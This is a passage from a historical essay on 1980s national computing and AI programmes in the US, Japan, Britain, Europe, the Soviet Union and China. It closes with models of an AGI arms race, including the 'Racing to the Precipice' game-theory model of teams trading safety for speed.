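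McCarthy expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted it would make them intelligent within ten years, because some of the goals depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked, he was told that "no-one" at ICOT was working on common-sense reasoning, his own subject.

He also explained why ICOT, with only forty engineers, had caused such a stir. Journalists had grown tired of the energy crisis, Japan had taken the lead in making cars, and AI was getting one of the bursts of publicity that seemed to come about every seven years. Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their governments, writing as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He agreed with the book that American industry had serious weaknesses, and suggested that American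 universities were producing as many lawyers as engineers.

McCarthy thought a centrally planned project modelled on the Apollo moon programme would be disastrous for AI. He wanted the government to fund the best proposals researchers submitted, the arrangement under which his own laboratory had flourished. His technical forecast was nevertheless sound, and he made it when the Fifth Generation project was only in its second year.

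### Kahn's proposal

The American programme began with Robert Kahn, who had helped design the protocols that connect the internet. In 1979 he became director of DARPA's computing office, IPTO. The agency's funding had fallen steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976 and had still not recovered. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, reports that Kahn took the job on condition that his office's budget would grow. By 1982 it had reached $82 million.

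Kahn believed that microelectronics, multiprocessor computers, and AI were all close to major advances, and that American universities had more talent than their funding could support. In the autumn of 1981 he proposed a large new programme to Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director. Japan was unveiling its project at the same time, but Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

The two men toured the country to test the idea. Companies were cool to it, but university researchers were enthusiastic, and some were frightened of Japan. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". He feared that Japanese companies would take American research and get to market first.

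In a September 1982 proposal, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. He justified the amount by competition with Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

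The memory chip comparison was fair, but the spending comparison looks doubtful. Even at Ishikawa's exchange rate, the Fifth Generation project cost an average of about $38 million a year, less than half of IPTO's 1982 budget. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because IPTO funded much besides AI and Japan had other computer projects, including a $200 million project for high-speed scientific machines.

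Other parts of the government were in no hurry. A White House committee on supercomputers met in January 1983 but could not agree on anything. The Intelligence Community Staff then sent a memo asking three intelligence agencies whether they expected Japan's fifth generation project to succeed and how its success would affect them. The memo's writer saw no strong commitment to "any concentrated reaction to the potential Japanese computer project". CIA analysts sent an assessment of Japan's prospects, but when the agency released the correspondence in 2010, it withheld the 26 pages that followed their covering note.

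### Cooper's changes to the plan

Cooper liked Kahn's idea but did not think he could persuade Congress to fund it. He had privately tried it on members and their aides. They were friendly but told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clear, hard-hitting case, which Cooper took to mean military products with delivery dates.

Kahn thought this was the wrong way to plan research. He wanted to build up what he called the technology base and let uses emerge from it, because nobody could know in advance what the research would make possible. He compared Cooper's demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper replied that Congress would not fund research without a specific goal.

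In a new draft in May 1983, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the external reason for the programme and added military applications, although he still called it "a fifth generation activity". Cooper remained dissatisfied. That autumn, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had recently joined DARPA, rewrite the document.

DARPA published *Strategic Computing* on 28 October 1983. Its summary and opening chapters discuss defending the United States against "massed forces" and larger armies, which in 1983 could only mean the Soviet Union and its allies. They do not mention Japan. To show the need for more adaptable machines, they give the example of a radar faced with four approaching aircraft that suddenly flew off in different directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four, and programmers at home needed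 several days to correct the fault.

The plan took the form of a pyramid, with infrastructure at the bottom, such as computer networks and services for making experimental chips. The next layers up were microelectronics, then new computer designs, and then intelligent functions, which included vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Military applications, one for each of the main armed services, were near the top, below the general goal, a broad base of machine intelligence. Kahn expected advances to move up through the layers, while Cooper expected the applications to drive the research.

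| Application | What DARPA planned | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | A driverless scout that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, inspect a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University's related NavLab vehicles continued |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | A computer that could converse with a pilot and help with navigation, aircraft systems and tactics | It yielded some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
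| Battle management (Navy) | A system of about 20,000 rules to estimate enemy forces, simulate possible strikes and draft plans | The Navy received two working systems for planning and analysis |

These goals were far beyond existing technology. DARPA's planners estimated that the land vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. For vision, the vehicle would need a computer that weighed no more than 500 pounds and was hundreds or thousands of times as fast as the machines then in use.

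DARPA planned to spend $50 million on the Strategic Computing Initiative in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Although Cooper emphasized military products, only about 16 percent of the money was for applications. Most of the rest was for the technology base and infrastructure that Kahn had wanted from the start.

### Three arguments for three audiences

Cooper, Kahn and Conway argued that the Strategic Computing Initiative would strengthen the technology base, keep the United States ahead of Japan and give the armed forces useful machines. They changed the emphasis to suit each audience.

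DARPA told computer scientists about the technology base first, Japan second and military products last. They were easy to persuade because the agency was adding the money to its existing computing budget, so nobody would lose a grant. Many doubted that the applications would work but regarded that as DARPA's problem. The main opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group whose members objected to "killer robots" and suspected a link to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

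The applications mattered most to the Pentagon and the White House. Roland and Shiman note that admirals and generals were unlikely to support research on chips for its own sake but might support a computer that helped a pilot hit his target. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* likewise attributes the choice of three military systems to Cooper's need for something he could sell in Washington.

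The programme's applications showed Congress what the country would get for its money, and DARPA's reputation for choosing good research also helped. But Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did most to persuade Congress, although Kahn and Cooper "had least conviction" in it.

In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He warned that what had happened to the car industry was about to happen to computers. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended that he spend substantially more. Feigenbaum testified two months later, adding to an alarm that had already reached Congress.

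Battista was reasoning from Japan's success in other industries, which was a weak comparison for AI because the Fifth Generation project depended on new software at least as much as on new machines. MITI had helped companies catch up in chips and other hardware, but *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) recounts that most of MITI's earlier joint software projects were embarrassing failures. In one, 200 engineers set out in 1966 to create a common programming language for three manufacturers' incompatible computers. They failed completely, and MITI dissolved the venture in 1972.

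Kahn and Cooper visited the project in Japan and came back believing that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong approach. They still used the Japanese threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later said. He added that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it.

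Cooper's account calls for some caution because he gave it to the historians after Japan's project had fallen short, when he could easily claim never to have been worried. Kahn had also cited the Japanese threat in an internal proposal, where he had only Cooper to convince. Still, the admission reflects poorly on Cooper, which makes it more believable, and McCarthy's review shows that an informed American could reach the same view of the project in 1983.

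Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act that Reagan signed on 8 December 1983.

### Brooks, Everett and the unsolved problems

In January 1983, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief and Cooper's superior, requested an advisory panel study of military uses for the new technology, partly to build support for the programme. The resulting report, the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), called DARPA's use of three specific applications "absolutely right" and insisted that the military programmes "are not knee-jerk responses" to Japan's.

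The panel was franker about the difficulties than DARPA had been. Nobody knew exactly how to make the land vehicle see, the pilot's associate understand speech, or the battle management system follow a changing situation. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a combat system might need 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second. Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to write, because someone first had to work out how a human expert made the decision.

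Two members went further in their dissents. Frederick Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett had helped create the computerised American air defence system of the 1950s. According to Roland and Shiman, both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA believed. Everett thought the armed forces mainly needed to understand their own problems better, not faster computers. Brooks feared the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended small, powerful computers of the kind the commercial market was already improving.

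Much of this criticism proved correct. It came too late to affect the decision, though, because Congress had approved the money a year earlier.

### What the $1 billion produced

By its own accounts, DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the Strategic Computing Initiative, but it did not achieve the programme's top goal, general machine intelligence. Researchers could not combine the various techniques of expert systems into one general-purpose program for many tasks, and they found no reliable way to turn camera images into an understanding of a scene. The land vehicle depended most on these two technologies.

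The researchers did better with speech recognition and natural language, where they met or exceeded the goals of 1983. They also showed that computers with very many processors could work, although they were extremely hard to program for most tasks. Thinking Machines, which made the best-known one, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. The logistics planner DART, a later addition to the programme, helped the armed forces organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Its supporters said that this alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. Roland and Shiman report this claim without testing it.

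The parts of the Strategic Computing programme were supposed to support one another, but they seldom did. Kahn, Cooper and Conway had all left by the end of 1985, and their successors kept changing how they ran the programme. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, did not believe that anyone could direct progress across a whole field, and he cut support for expert systems. Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab vehicle used an ordinary commercial laptop that had not come from the programme.

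*Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that calling the programme a failure would be misleading because its goals were so varied and had to change as the research advanced. That fairly describes the research, but Congress had paid for a specific set of machines. DARPA quietly ended the programme on 30 June 1993, and Congress did not ask for an accounting.

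### How Japan's project ended

ICOT's researchers built single-processor and parallel inference machines, as McCarthy had expected, but did not turn them into the intelligent computers of the original plan. The government extended the project from ten years to eleven but cut its budget for the last year from ¥7.2 billion to ¥3.6 billion. A smaller follow-on project began in April 1993, and many of the researchers went back to their companies. JIPDEC planned to spend the next two years spreading the technology to other users.

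The Fifth Generation project strengthened Japanese computer science, but it did not put Japan ahead. According to Roland and Shiman, the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Strategic Computing was only partly responsible, since the American computer industry was advancing quickly for other reasons and, as Kahn and Cooper had noticed, the Japanese had chosen an unpromising approach.

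The reports reaching Congress described Japan's intentions accurately but greatly exaggerated its prospects. Americans could have discovered the exaggeration at the time, because ICOT worked in the open. The main sponsors of the American programme did discover it, but they did not change their request.

### Japan, Reagan and the researchers

Strategic Computing meets the test of new money more clearly than most earlier cases, because DARPA added the funds to a computing budget that it otherwise left intact. Japan also appears in the decision documents, in Kahn's first proposal and in Battista's exchange with Cooper. The timing fits too, but only loosely. Congress voted two years after the Tokyo conference, and American officials still had no agreed response more than a year after it, so news of the project alone was not enough to make them act.

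The Strategic Computing Initiative might have been funded even without the Japanese project, because there were two other strong causes. The first was the defence build-up. Military budgets had been rising since the last years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, and DeLauer told Cooper early in the new administration that Reagan planned to double defence spending in five years. Advanced technology was central to Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, so a respected agency with a plan for intelligent weapons would probably have received some funding.

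The second was that university researchers wanted funds whether or not Japan was competing with them. Kahn had been rebuilding IPTO's budget since 1979, and the field had gained new confidence. In the chapter *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, Nilsson (2013), a veteran AI researcher, recalls that expert systems and speech and image understanding seemed to show great promise by the early 1980s.

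Neither Japan's project nor Reagan's defence buildup fully explains the support in Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives, where resistance to Reagan's defence increases grew after his first year. The argument about Japanese competition appealed to members who worried more about losing industries than about the Soviet military. Roland and Shiman write that many in Congress found Japan's project more alarming than the Soviet Union, Reagan's "evil empire". They list the Japanese project as one of four causes of the initiative, along with Kahn's technical ideas, Reagan's policies and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper, and decline to guess what would have happened without any one of them.

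Without Japan's project, DARPA would most likely have started a smaller or slower programme. The project helped to justify the amount Kahn asked for and made it easier for Congress to agree. The applications came from Cooper's view of the armed forces and the research from Kahn's view of computing, so Japan did not determine what DARPA bought.

Fear of Japan protected Strategic Computing's budget only briefly. Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, and Reagan shielded missile defence from the resulting cuts, so they fell more heavily on programmes such as Strategic Computing. Saul Amarel, Kahn's successor, spent much of his two years at DARPA trying to recover the lost money. The Fifth Generation project was then only about halfway through its planned ten years.

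### The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991

By the late 1980s, DARPA's computing managers had shifted their focus from machine intelligence to computing speed. They joined other federal agencies in a plan to build faster computers and networks for solving large scientific problems, and the White House science office announced the plan in September 1989. Senator Al Gore was its leading supporter in Congress.

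Several of President George H. W. Bush's advisers opposed anything that resembled industrial policy, in which a government chooses particular industries or companies to support. Michael Boskin, his chief economic adviser, reportedly said that he saw no difference between potato chips and semiconductor chips. In April 1990, Craig Fields lost his job as DARPA's director in a dispute over industrial policy.

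Appealing to foreign competition had worked well in 1983, but by 1990 it was a liability. On 8 January 1990, officials from the agencies met Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley. Roland and Shiman report that the group agreed to base the case for the plan on the country's need for fast computers and networks, because arguing from competitiveness would sound too much like industrial policy.

The White House eventually gave way, largely because of Bromley. Its budget request for fiscal year 1992 included $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before. Bush signed the High-Performance Computing Act on 9 December 1991. The law provided no funding, so the agencies still had to obtain the money through their annual budgets.

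## How Britain, Western Europe, the Soviet Union and China responded in the 1980s

Observers from Britain and fourteen other countries attended the Tokyo conference of October 1981. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, the computer scientist Gaines recalled that the announcement of the Japanese programme came as a shock and that Western research quickly reoriented to match it. AI researchers gained money and a standing they had lacked.

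Over the next five years Britain, the European Community, the Soviet Union and China all started large computing programmes, though not all for the same reason. Britain was largely responding to Japan. *Project START*, an article on the Soviet programme, presents both the British and the European programmes as answers to "Japan's challenge", but European planners had begun work before the Tokyo conference. The scientists who proposed China's programme were reacting mainly to American missile defence.

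### The Lighthill report

British AI researchers entered the 1980s in a weak position because their main funder had lost confidence in them. As the Science Research Council received more applications for AI research in the early 1970s, its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies.

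Lighthill divided AI into three categories. The first, "advanced automation", aimed to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading printed characters. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third, building robots, was supposed to connect the other two. He found some respectable results in automation and brain modelling but very little in robotics, and without that connection he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

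Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". As a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows so fast that a more powerful computer hardly helps. Programs succeeded only when people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. His example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. He thought this was a serious setback for AI's more ambitious hopes, but Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's developers, took the same finding as the basis for expert systems.

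McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no specific papers. According to the House of Lords' 2018 report *AI in the UK*, two of Lighthill's British critics, Stuart Sutherland and Donald Michie, argued that a large investment in basic research was justified if Britain was to compete internationally. They did not win the argument, and confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade. Several prominent researchers left for American laboratories.

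### Britain's Alvey Programme

The campaign for a new programme began with a threatened budget cut. In September 1981 the research council, by then called the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), planned to reduce its spending on microelectronics by 25 percent over five years. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, reconstructs what followed from interviews with 61 people. Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics company GEC, chaired the SERC committee that stood to lose the money. Before the Tokyo conference, he and a colleague decided that the best defence was to propose a large national programme. Michie and Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming, were already lobbying the same committee for a programme in AI.

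Clarke's first attempts failed. SERC would accept a bigger budget only if another body supplied the money, and to get that money he needed a national initiative. Meanwhile, the six British observers came home from Tokyo convinced that the Japanese were serious about creating a new kind of computing. In January 1982 all six joined Clarke and others for a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford. They proposed spending £250 million over five years, on top of existing budgets, with "intelligent knowledge-based systems" as the single focus. *To every thing there is a season* (Georghiou, 2018) explains that researchers had chosen this term for AI to avoid any association with the Lighthill report.

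The government then asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to examine the idea. Half of its twelve members worked for computer, electronics or telecommunications companies. Its only university member received his invitation the day after the first meeting. The committee raised the total to £352 million but reduced the emphasis on AI:

| Area | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 | Alvey committee, September 1982 |
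|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | £65 million | £90 million |
| Computer-aided chip design | £45 million | £25 million |
| Software engineering | £30 million | £70 million |
| Human–computer interfaces | £5 million | £44 million |
| AI research | £30 million | £26 million |
| Demonstration projects | £30 million, all in AI | £58 million |

The British government announced on 28 April 1983 that it would contribute £200 million over five years: £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million through SERC for universities and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence. Companies would pay half the cost of their own research. The committee had wanted the state to cover 90 percent of some projects, but ministers thought that companies paying so little might do research for its own sake.

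According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, ministers cited "the increasing threat of overseas competition" as a reason in their statement but did not name a country. In the debate, Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, said the Japanese were making a major national effort and Britain had to respond. When asked what Japan was spending, he had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey committee's report.

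The programme redirected funds that the departments already expected to have. Ministers said that the money "will not add to existing allocations" in the departments' spending plans. Japan's project still looks like a trigger for a programme of this size, because Clarke had failed to get the money without it and Margaret Thatcher's government was opposed in principle to picking industrial winners. Lobbying probably helped too. Georghiou repeats an allegation that the head of GEC persuaded Thatcher to support the programme against her instincts.

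The motive was mainly commercial, but the armed forces had more influence than one would expect from their £40 million. One person involved in the approval told Keliher that the Ministry of Defence backed the plan firmly while ministers hesitated and critics complained of "running scared of Japan". The ministry also managed the work on chips, which its suppliers GEC, Plessey and Ferranti wanted. Keliher roughly estimated that, by value, half of the chip research and a tenth of the AI research was wholly or mainly for defence.

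Alvey's administrators committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 companies. Georghiou, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that it largely met its technical objectives and strengthened university research. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* credits it with bringing leading scientists back to Britain, which would have undone some of the damage of the 1970s.

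The commercial results were poor. University researchers complained that few companies could or would use their work. One project was delayed by a rule requiring British hardware, which someone compared to driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari. GEC and Plessey continued to lose ground, and by the late 1980s Britain had a large trade deficit in information technology. The official evaluation put much of the blame on the restriction to "pre-competitive" research, work too early to yield products. The government rejected proposals for a successor, and national coordination of AI research ended.

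### ESPRIT

The European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT) grew out of concern about market share. In 1979 Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, saw that European computer companies were falling behind their American and Japanese competitors and rarely worked across borders. He brought together twelve large manufacturers, including GEC, Plessey, Siemens, Philips and Olivetti, whose technical panels drew up the programme with little involvement from officials. The panels chose microelectronics, software, advanced information processing, office systems and computer-integrated manufacturing as its research areas.

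Keliher concludes that ESPRIT was in no way a response to the Fifth Generation project, which it predated. This is convincing for the programme's origin but less certain for its approval, because the final proposal reached the Community's governments in May 1982, seven months after the Tokyo conference, when alarm about Japan was at its height. They approved the first five-year phase in February 1984. It cost about 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), half from the Community and half from the participants.

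Some of the influence people attributed to Japan came from ESPRIT. Clarke had ESPRIT in mind as a model when he first considered a national programme. The industrialist who drafted the Alvey committee's section on chips refused to start from scratch and instead edited ESPRIT's draft plan. Georghiou says ESPRIT copied Alvey's form of cooperation between companies and universities. Each programme could have influenced the other, since GEC, Plessey and the computer maker ICL helped plan both and Alvey's projects started first.

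ESPRIT lasted until 1998, much longer than Alvey, and Britain relied on it more heavily after Alvey ended. Its rules for joint projects became the model for later European research programmes. There is less evidence that it restored European companies' competitiveness. One of Alvey's directors, defending his own work, told Keliher only that Britain would still finish two or three years behind the United States and Japan, but would have been further behind without the two programmes.

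### Soviet AI and Project START

Soviet scientists had their own evidence of a gap well before 1981. The Academy of Sciences set up its first council on AI in 1973 under Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general. Two years later an international AI conference in Tbilisi attracted 220 foreign scientists, and in 1977 a Soviet group toured American laboratories. Kirtchik reports in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that the visitors thought Soviet theory was about as advanced as American theory and in places better, but found themselves behind in funding, training, equipment and applications.

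In 1986 Pospelov asked the Academy for a stronger AI organisation, citing the gap with the United States. He estimated that the Soviet Union had about 250 people in the field, while the United States probably had several thousand. The Academy created a separate AI council, and in 1987 it made AI a high priority and recommended reopening university departments of computational linguistics. These gains were mostly organisational, and Kirtchik gives no figures for new spending. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

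Pospelov's group had little interest in imitating American or Japanese AI. Pospelov told the Academy that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". He and his colleagues regarded computers as tools for people and wanted to use them chiefly to manage the planned economy. Their Granite project was meant to link the separate management systems of Soviet industry into one network, an ambition dating from the cybernetics of the 1960s. They avoided statistical methods. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose theory of statistical learning later became internationally important, did not belong to the Academy's AI bodies.

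START was closer to a direct answer to Japan. The Soviet authorities set it up in 1985 as a three-year research group to develop a new generation of computers, led from Novosibirsk by the computer scientist Vadim Kotov. Its budget is unclear. Its engineers designed a family of parallel machines called MARS and a workstation called Kronos, but neither went into mass production. Soviet researchers could evidently still design original computers, but the electronics industry held them back, as it had in the 1960s.

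### China's 863 Programme

In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, urging him to invest in strategically important technology. Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun had all worked on China's nuclear weapons, missiles or satellites. They pointed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme that Reagan had proposed in a speech in March 1983, and to Eureka, a civil research programme that Western European governments had founded in 1985, partly in response to Reagan's initiative.

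Deng endorsed the proposal that month and told government departments to begin planning at once. According to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*, the government launched the programme in November. Its name, 863, stands for the year and month of the letter. The short interval suggests that the letter helped trigger the programme, although official histories favour a story about far-sighted scientists and a decisive leader.

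The scientists had a military example to consider, but the government gave priority to civil uses. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes the programme's purpose as meeting the challenges of a worldwide technological revolution and competition. The programme covered biotechnology, spaceflight, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Intelligent computer systems were one theme within information technology, and automation included work on robots. The amount spent on intelligent computing is uncertain, but it was probably a modest part of the total because the programme supported so many other subjects.

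The encyclopedia article *Program 863* puts state funding at around 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans. It lists the Loongson processors, the Tianhe supercomputers and the Shenzhou spacecraft among the results. The programme ran until 2016, when the government merged it into a larger one. The United States never built the missile shield that had worried the four scientists, and it ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993.

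### Markets, weapons and copied designs

Fear of losing markets was enough to start programmes, even under a British government that disliked industrial policy, but it was less effective at securing and sustaining their funding. The Ministry of Defence spent more than £2 billion a year on research and development in the 1980s, about fifty times the state's average annual contribution to Alvey. Ministers also judged Alvey by sales, which a programme of early research could hardly deliver within five years. In the United States, fear of Japanese competition had led to more funding, but through the Pentagon, where Cooper could also promise weapons.

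ESPRIT is the main exception, since it had a commercial purpose and lasted about fifteen years. It also had a political purpose, European integration, that did not depend on sales. China's programme lasted even longer, but the country's leaders faced no elections and wanted to modernise the whole economy, so the programme's survival is weak evidence of how strong the military motive was.

Governments copied the idea of a national programme more readily than their rivals' technical plans. In Britain, the Abingdon workshop came closest to following Japan's focus on AI, but the companies on the Alvey committee then moved the money towards chips and software they already wanted to develop. The committee also considered a central laboratory like Japan's ICOT but quickly rejected it. One member thought companies would refuse to use technology invented elsewhere.

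Chinese planners at first intended their intelligent computer theme to follow Japan's Fifth Generation project. By 1990 they could see that the Japanese were struggling, and a new national centre under the computer scientist Li Guojie turned to general-purpose parallel computers. In 1993 it completed the first, Dawning-1, which used ordinary commercial processors.

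## Models of a race to build AGI, 1997–2025

By the mid-1990s Japan's Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and Alvey had all ended, and none had produced a machine with general intelligence. A few writers outside government began to ask what states would do if such a machine became feasible. At first they reasoned mainly by comparison with nuclear weapons. From the early 2010s they also used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

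### Early predictions

One of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a warning about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He meant AI that could rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge and take over almost any industrial or military task that needed human intelligence. It did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as it could run a factory, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle.

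Gubrud's main subject was molecular nanotechnology, which he expected to produce tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. The machines would double in number with each generation, so a country that began an arms build-up one generation after its rival might have only half as many weapons. He thought AI that could run factories and armies without people would create much the same danger, even if the nanotechnology never worked.

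Gubrud also predicted that a race for nanotechnology would probably begin, and governments would pay for it, when the goal seemed about five years of effort away. Until then, without a "compelling threat" like the one behind the early atomic bomb project, sceptics would prevail and researchers would have to show immediate returns. He doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead, but he expected a race anyway because each country would fear that another might.

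Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar prediction about AI itself. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) started from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and technical progress speeds up enormously. A slightly better drone would not upset the balance between great powers, because a lagging country could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. But in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could amount to many generations of technology. A state "might launch an AI Manhattan Project" to get that lead. States that distrusted their rivals, or wanted such power for themselves, would have strong reasons to speed up research and bring it under government control. Shulman's colleagues Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made much the same prediction in 2012.

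Some people in the American armed forces already reasoned this way. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's account of discussing the risks of advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They agreed that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. This informal conversation is weak evidence of official policy, but nobody in it needed a report of an actual foreign programme to reach that conclusion.

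Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, tried to work out what would lead states to spend heavily on AGI. In 1932 no amount of money could have bought an atomic bomb within three years, because nobody had yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on. By 1942 scientists had reached that stage, which Levin and Maas called a "runway". They expected states to sprint towards AGI once they believed research had reached the same stage. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, equivalent to roughly $80 billion in 2020.

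Levin and Maas thought that only a few wealthy states could afford a sprint to build AGI, but by 2025 the largest American technology companies were together spending several times as much each year, mostly on data centres. Their warning that a government might start too early, for which they gave Strategic Computing as an example, was better founded.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, which concerns safety more than funding, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

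Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. When *µ* is high, capability matters more than risk-taking, because cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Teams do not care who wins when *e* = 0, and they regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

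Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *dse*/*µ*. But the team also adds a risk of *d* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

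When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, its equilibrium level of safety precautions is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* measures how much each team minds a rival winning. Stronger teams take more care, and the strongest always wins. A disaster is most likely when even the strongest team has low capability.

When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, *Δ*, matters. The leader wants its safety level, *s*, to be as high as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth less than *s* − *Δ* to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

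Two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If they know neither capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.6, and the first team wins with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If they know both capabilities, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

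Now suppose that the second team's capability is only 0.4. A leader who knows this can afford complete safety, whereas one who knows only its own capability still accepts a 25 percent risk. Information about a rival can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rival is. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

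| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', and lower enmity always makes it safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Learning about rivals does not always raise the risk, however. In the third row, where skill matters less and enmity is moderate, a weak team that knows only its own capability cuts its safety sharply, while a team that can see it has a comfortable lead does not have to.

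### What the model implies for threat reports

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that everyone's information is correct, but Cold War threat reports were seldom accurate. With the same payoffs, an exaggerated report of a rival's progress, like those behind the missile gap, would make the leader careless. If the leader in the example is really 1.1 ahead but believes a report that the gap is 0.3, it will needlessly accept a 70 percent chance of disaster.

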